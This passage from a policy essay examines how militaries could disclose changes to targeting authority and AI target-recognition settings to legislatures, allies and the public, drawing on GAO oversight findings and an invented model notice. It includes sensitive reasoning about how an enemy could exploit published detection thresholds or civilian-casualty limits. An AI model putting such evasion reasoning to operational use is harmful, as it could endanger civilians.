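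Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made a different proposal in 2021, before Horowitz joined the Pentagon office that oversaw the directive's revision. They suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other. Two navies could agree on how their uncrewed boats would behave at close range and talk privately after a near miss. Each could watch whether the other's boats followed the rules, and neither would have to describe its software.

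#### The problem of checking software

Promises about who approves an attack are much harder to verify by observation. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look the same as one that does not. Examining the drone's computer would help, but a later software update could change whether it waits for approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that even in wars that journalists cover closely, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

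Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed a partial answer in 2013. The weapon's control system would save a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. A program would then compute a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the record. The state would lodge the code with an international body straight away and keep the record secret. If someone later challenged the attack, the state would hand over the record and inspectors would compute the code again. Matching codes would indicate that nobody had changed the record since the state lodged the code.

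This would prevent a government from inventing an operator's approval months after a disaster, but the government could still lodge a false record at the time, or none at all. Inspectors could compare the number of codes with the number of attacks others observed, which would be practical for a few missile strikes at sea but much harder for thousands of small drones. The records would also have to include the model version and the threshold for inspectors to tell whether either had changed.

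Selective reporting is harder to prevent than forgery. A government could describe its cautious ship-defence system at length and omit the drones it uses in cities, and the phrase "appropriate information" would permit this. Candid states might also look worse than silent ones. If Britain reported ten cases in which it allowed attacks without individual approval and Russia reported none, a careless reader would think Britain was more reckless. A fixed form with the same questions for every state would make omissions easier to see, because they would appear as blank answers.

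Even a selective report can be useful later because it commits a government to a definite account. When the Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists, reporters could compare the denial with a lecture one of its officers had given the year before. Officials drafting a false annual report would know that a soldier or a leaked document could expose it in the same way.

Allies have the best reason to start sharing this information, and they need less verification than rivals do. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Two governments could exchange their classification criteria in confidence before their forces operate in the same airspace, and tell each other when an update changes them. This would not inform the public, but each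 government could test its own aircraft against the other's criteria in advance.

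## Which changes can be made public without helping an enemy

Allies can share targeting criteria in confidence, but anything a government tells its public also reaches its enemies. Armed forces therefore have good reason to withhold some changes to targeting authority. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a change to a software setting than for a change to the rank of the officer who approves an attack, even when a single classified order contains both.

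### The case for secrecy

Dunlap (2018), a retired Air Force lawyer, points out that non-state fighters very often wear no uniform and embed themselves among civilians. Suppose a militia learns that a field commander may approve strikes expected to kill up to 15 civilians. It could then keep at least 16 civilians in every building it uses. The commander would have to refer each strike to headquarters, and the fighters might leave before the answer came. A disclosure meant to protect civilians would then put them in more danger.

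The worry that disclosure could help an enemy has some basis in experience. According to StrategyPage's *Enemy Exploits the Rules of Engagement* (2007), insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan used human shields because they knew that American rules emphasised avoiding civilian casualties. This did not make the insurgents safe, but it slowed American forces because a strike near civilians needed a higher-level decision.

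Publishing a target detector's operating threshold, the score at which it reports an object, could help a more sophisticated enemy. If he has captured a drone with the detector aboard, he can photograph his missile launchers under different nets and paint, see how the detector scores each disguise, and use the threshold to tell which disguises are good enough. Publishing error rates from the battlefield could help him too. If a headquarters published how many "launchers" in one district had turned out to be something else, he would learn how well his decoys worked.

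Advance notice can also give away a plan. If a command announces that, from Monday, its officers may attack lorries on a coastal road without asking headquarters, the enemy will use another road and may guess that an offensive is coming.

Reporting also takes time. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to figures from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. That weakens the objection that reporting is too much work, but it also makes it easier to send Congress reports that nobody has thought through.

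### The case for disclosure

Legislators fund wars and can restrict or end them. A legislature that accepted strikes on known commanders might object to strikes on anyone a program selects, but it can't do so unless it knows about the change.

Disclosure also helps keep attacks lawful. If a military lawyer approved a detector when 14% of its nominations were wrong, both the lawyer and the commander need to know if that figure has risen to 37%. They need internal notice more than publicity, but a duty to inform outsiders forces the staff to write down the change, which the lawyer and the commander can then read.

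Allies must obey their own laws and protect their own aircraft. A government that supplies intelligence for a strike may share responsibility if the strike is unlawful, so it has reason to ask how its partner chooses targets, and it may stop sharing intelligence if it gets no answer.

Disclosure also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Commercial satellite images showed a football pitch at the school in Minab while the American database still listed a military site. No armed force will publish its target list before an attack, so outsiders could not have corrected that entry. But if Central Command had published a rule on how recently staff must have checked each target file, outsiders could have pointed out that the rule was too lax, or later that staff had broken it.

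Silence can also leave the public unsure whether the rules have changed. The Cipher Brief reported that after the strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017, rising civilian casualties led some people to ask whether the coalition had relaxed its rules of engagement. A dated public notice of any change, or a credible statement that there had been none, would have answered the question.

### Why governments advertise their weapons

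Governments often give up secrecy when publicity suits them. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. It released video of the attack and announced that some drones had lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along routes planned in advance.

The announcement warned Russia that jamming radio links might not protect its aircraft, which could deter some operations and force Russia to spread its air defences more thinly. It also showed foreign donors that Ukrainian drones were worth paying for. Ukraine's government platform, Brave1, promotes the country's defence start-ups to investors and military buyers, and their best selling point is a record of use in combat. Britain's deal in August 2026 to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data suggests that this reputation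 has value.

The US Army has also publicised its target-recognition software. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* relays an Army announcement that one of its research centres had tested the software with an operational unit. The Army trains the software on images from various environments so that it can spot hidden or camouflaged targets, and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

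An army that publicises its software's ability to detect camouflaged targets cannot easily argue that the software's existence is secret. Such publicity is still a poor substitute for notice of changes to targeting authority. Ukraine's announcement described what the drones could do but gave little information about how often they made mistakes or who could allow one to finish an attack without its operator. Armed forces have strong incentives to publicise their strengths, exaggerate some of them and leave out the conditions of use.

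### What an enemy could do with each detail

The arguments for secrecy concern particular details, so a government can test each argument separately. In the table, "at once" means within 30 days after a change takes effect, the period American law already uses for several notices to Congress.

| Detail | What an enemy could gain | Who could learn it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The fact and date of a change | Very little after the event | The public, at once |
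| Level of command that approves attacks | A rough idea of how quickly approval comes | The public, at once |
| Target class | A reason to hide or replace those objects | The public, at once if the enemy already knows they are targets, otherwise after the first attacks |
| Civilian casualty threshold | The number of civilians that would delay a strike | A cleared committee at once; the public after the operation, or after two years if it is still going on |
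| Operating threshold | How good a disguise must be, if he has a copy of the detector | A cleared committee only |
| Model version | Nothing from an arbitrary label, a great deal from the weights | The public gets the label at once; a cleared committee can ask for technical details |
| Error rates | Which disguises and decoys work | The public gets a rough range for wrong nominations at once and exact totals later; a cleared committee gets the rate of missed targets |
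| Results after use | Little about attacks he saw, more about decoys | The public, as totals, after about six months |

Disclosing which level of command approves strikes helps an enemy least. In 2016, during the war, Colonel Warren confirmed that authority over strikes in Iraq and Syria had moved to field commanders. Disclosing special conditions for approval helps an enemy more. An article published by the Cato Institute describes rules under which American troops in Iraq could not enter a mosque, even during fighting, unless the senior regional commander approved in coordination with two Iraqi ministries. An insurgent inside a mosque who knew this could expect a delay before soldiers entered, though the soldiers could still return fire or call in an air strike. A government could therefore publish the ordinary level of approval and keep some exceptions secret.

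Changes to target classes are harder to judge. Once aircraft have burned a few oil trucks, the trucks' owners know that oil trucks are targets, and a public notice might persuade civilian drivers to stay away. Before the first attack, the same notice would mainly help the enemy move its fuel.

The civilian casualty threshold is the hardest case, and the American record is inconsistent. In May 2013 the White House published a standard requiring near-certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. That is close to announcing a threshold of zero, and any militant who read it could work out that a single civilian beside him might prevent a strike. The administration evidently thought the benefits of publishing outweighed this risk. But the standard covered occasional strikes outside war zones, where American forces could usually wait for another chance, which is harder for troops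 under bombardment from a launcher.

StrategyPage also reports that insurgents worked out roughly what the rules were from observation and experience. But a fighter who sees aircraft hit one house and spare another does not know how many civilians the analysts expected to find in either, or whether anybody had noticed the second house, so the exact limit on civilian casualties would tell him something new. Learning the limit would help him most if it were low, because human shields are less useful when it is high. An army that had just raised its limit would therefore have a weaker military reason to hide the figure, but a stronger political one. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying anything merely to prevent embarrassment.

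Releasing the threshold after the operation removes most of the risk of helping an enemy. The figure of 30 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, can no longer help anyone avoid an air strike in that invasion. The two-year limit exists because some operations last for decades, and a committee could extend it if officials showed that the old figure could still help an enemy.

Changes to software thresholds need different treatment, because their effects are far more informative to the public than the numbers are, and less useful to an enemy. The public learns almost nothing from hearing that a score has gone from 0.80 to 0.65, because the numbers have meaning only for one version of one detector. An enemy with a copy of that version could use them.

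The two error rates also differ in how much they would help an enemy. The public can use the share of nominations that are wrong to judge how much the officers have to catch, and a rough figure from tests does not reveal which decoys work. An enemy can use the share of real launchers that the detector misses to estimate his chances of hiding one. Separate figures for launchers under nets, or for launchers in towns, would help him even more, so only the committee should have them.

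An arbitrary model label such as "Version 14" is harmless to publish, because an enemy can learn little from it beyond the probable number of versions. The name of a commercial model could matter more, because an enemy might be able to rent the same model and look for its weaknesses.

### Deeks's double black box

This division gives the most sensitive details to a committee, which is useful only if its members can understand them and act on them. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, doubts that the present system allows either. *The Double Black Box*, her summary in Just Security of her 2025 book, argues that national security decisions already form one black box, because the executive classifies so much, Congress has few expert staff and courts usually defer to the president. AI adds another, because users and even programmers often cannot tell why a system made a particular recommendation.

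Official secrecy and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions make each other worse. An overseer who wants to know whether a secret strike was lawful has always had to get the facts from officials. With AI involved, the officials may not know why the program chose the target, so even a candid answer may not settle the matter. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might have discovered how the program behaves. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, adds that legislators may not know why an AI-enabled weapon failed or what part autonomy played in civilian deaths, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

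The Minab strike only partly illustrates the problem of opaque programs. Outsiders mostly still lack ordinary information that the Pentagon has withheld, such as who approved the target and how long anyone looked at it. Even if the program had been perfectly transparent, the investigation would still be unreleased. Lavender is a better example, because even an officer with full access could not have explained a man's score without understanding how the program weighed his phone records.

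Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action, or at least to require reports on how the agencies use AI. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, so that members could get technical advice from outside the Pentagon. Inside the executive branch, she suggests a review process for risky AI tools, similar to the processes Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. Where these checks fail, she hopes that allies and technology companies will apply pressure, because the government needs their cooperation and they can see some of what it does. According to Patel, she calls in the book for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use national security AI, and cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example.

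Patel likes most of these ideas but thinks several would be hard to carry out. Laws on covert action and war powers are written for discrete events that the president can report, whereas a program that supports commanders may run continuously and produce huge numbers of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which ones it wanted to hear about, and might lack the expertise to evaluate them. Public explanations could be boilerplate. She also doubts that companies urging the government to adopt AI will restrain it.

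Her objection about discrete events is a good argument against reporting every recommendation, but a weaker one against reporting changes, because somebody releases a new version or alters a setting at a particular time, and Congress could exempt small changes.

The objection about boilerplate is harder to answer. One possible model Deeks lists is the existing duty to report changes in the legal framework for using force. Under that law, Congress has received a public notice only one sentence long. Events since the book came out support what both women say about companies. Anthropic refused a contract term on autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

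Patel suggests requiring agencies to review secret documents for release. Congress has required this for important opinions of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and the redacted versions have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. She infers that agencies can release more about AI than they usually admit. The comparison is imperfect because a court opinion already explains its reasoning, whereas somebody would have to write an explanation for a changed setting.

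### Notice depends on records

A law requiring notice would achieve little if the Pentagon did not know how its software was performing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) gives some idea of whether it does. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI projects or uses in February 2026. The officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Separate GAO work on generative AI noted that the department is exempt from a requirement for federal agencies to submit inventories of their AI uses.

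GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
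| Do any of its requirements match the department's principles for responsible AI? | 4 said none did |

Monitoring matters because software can get worse after it passes its tests. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes GAO's 2022 explanation that an AI system needs continuous monitoring to make sure new data do not harm its performance. If nobody monitors a detector in use, its managers can report only the performance that tests predicted.

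The three cases with "don't know" answers may still end up with monitoring. Some projects were at an early stage, and GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the department. The seven who answered yes were describing what they intended to do. Even good monitoring of outputs might not record who changed a threshold and when.

The principles have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that "it's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The division that promotes the principles was allowed ten staff but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the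 department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, and that the working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

Three people cannot track every setting in 378 projects. The services are supposed to run their own oversight, but they may not have the information they need. An Air Force respondent told GAO that suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Brennan Center also questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. If a contractor holds the test results for the launcher detector, the command cannot report anything unless the contract gives it a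 right to those results.

The GAO report is also a small test of the argument for secrecy. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, summarised the projects, including sensors that would help the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle detect drones, and target recognition for uncrewed naval craft. Rivals clearly read these documents. The newspaper described the purpose of each project but gave no thresholds or error rates that would help anyone evade the sensors.

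### A model notice

The two notices below follow a decision by Eastern Command, an invented headquarters, to lower the operating threshold of the invented launcher detector. The committee receives its version within a week, and the public version follows within 30 days.

#### Public version, 28 March

> On 3 March Eastern Command changed a setting in software that looks for missile launchers in satellite and drone images. The software now recommends more objects to the officers who review targets. It cannot attack anything itself. We have not retrained it, and it is still version 14. The head of operations ordered the change to find more of the launchers that were firing at cities. In tests, the software found more launchers with the new setting but also made more mistakes. We expect between a quarter and a half of its recommendations to be wrong, compared with less than a fifth before. Officers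 will have less time to review each one. The same officers approve attacks as before, and they must still positively identify every target. We have not changed the rules of engagement or the limit on expected civilian deaths. The setting expires on 1 June unless the commander renews it, and we will announce any renewal. By 1 December we will publish the number of attacks that began with a recommendation from this software and the number that we know hit the wrong object. The defence committees have a classified version of this notice.

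#### Classified version, 10 March

> This change applies to the three northern districts. On 3 March, a contractor's engineer entered it on the written order of the head of operations. The command's lawyer reviewed the test results on 2 March. We told the two allies who receive our target lists on 4 March.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operating threshold | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Launchers found, out of 200 in the test | 120 | 170 |
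| Other objects wrongly reported, out of 9,800 | about 20 | 98 |
| Share of nominations that are wrong | 14% | 37% |
| Average review time | about 3 minutes | about 1.6 minutes |
| Wrong targets we expect reviewers to approve | about 2 | 10 to 20 |

> For the last figure, we assumed that reviewers catch eight or nine mistakes in ten, but we have not measured this at the new pace. From 12 March we will add known mistakes to their lists and count how many they approve. If they approve more than one in ten, we will restore the old setting or add reviewers. The test included few civilian lorries with long loads and few launchers under nets. We also assumed 200 launchers among 10,000 objects. In a district with only 20, we would expect the software to report about 17 launchers and 100 other objects, so about 85% of its nominations would be wrong. We will send a corrected notice if this happens.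 For each nomination we keep the image, score, threshold, software version, review time and decision, and committee staff may inspect these records.

A general would probably be reluctant to sign the public version, and could most easily avoid embarrassment by replacing the range with a vague statement that the change "may affect performance". Congress could prevent this by requiring the command to pick one of the ranges printed on a form, for example under 10%, 10 to 25%, 25 to 50% or over 50%. Officials could still choose a test that gives a flattering result, so the committee's staff would have to compare the reported range with results from the field.
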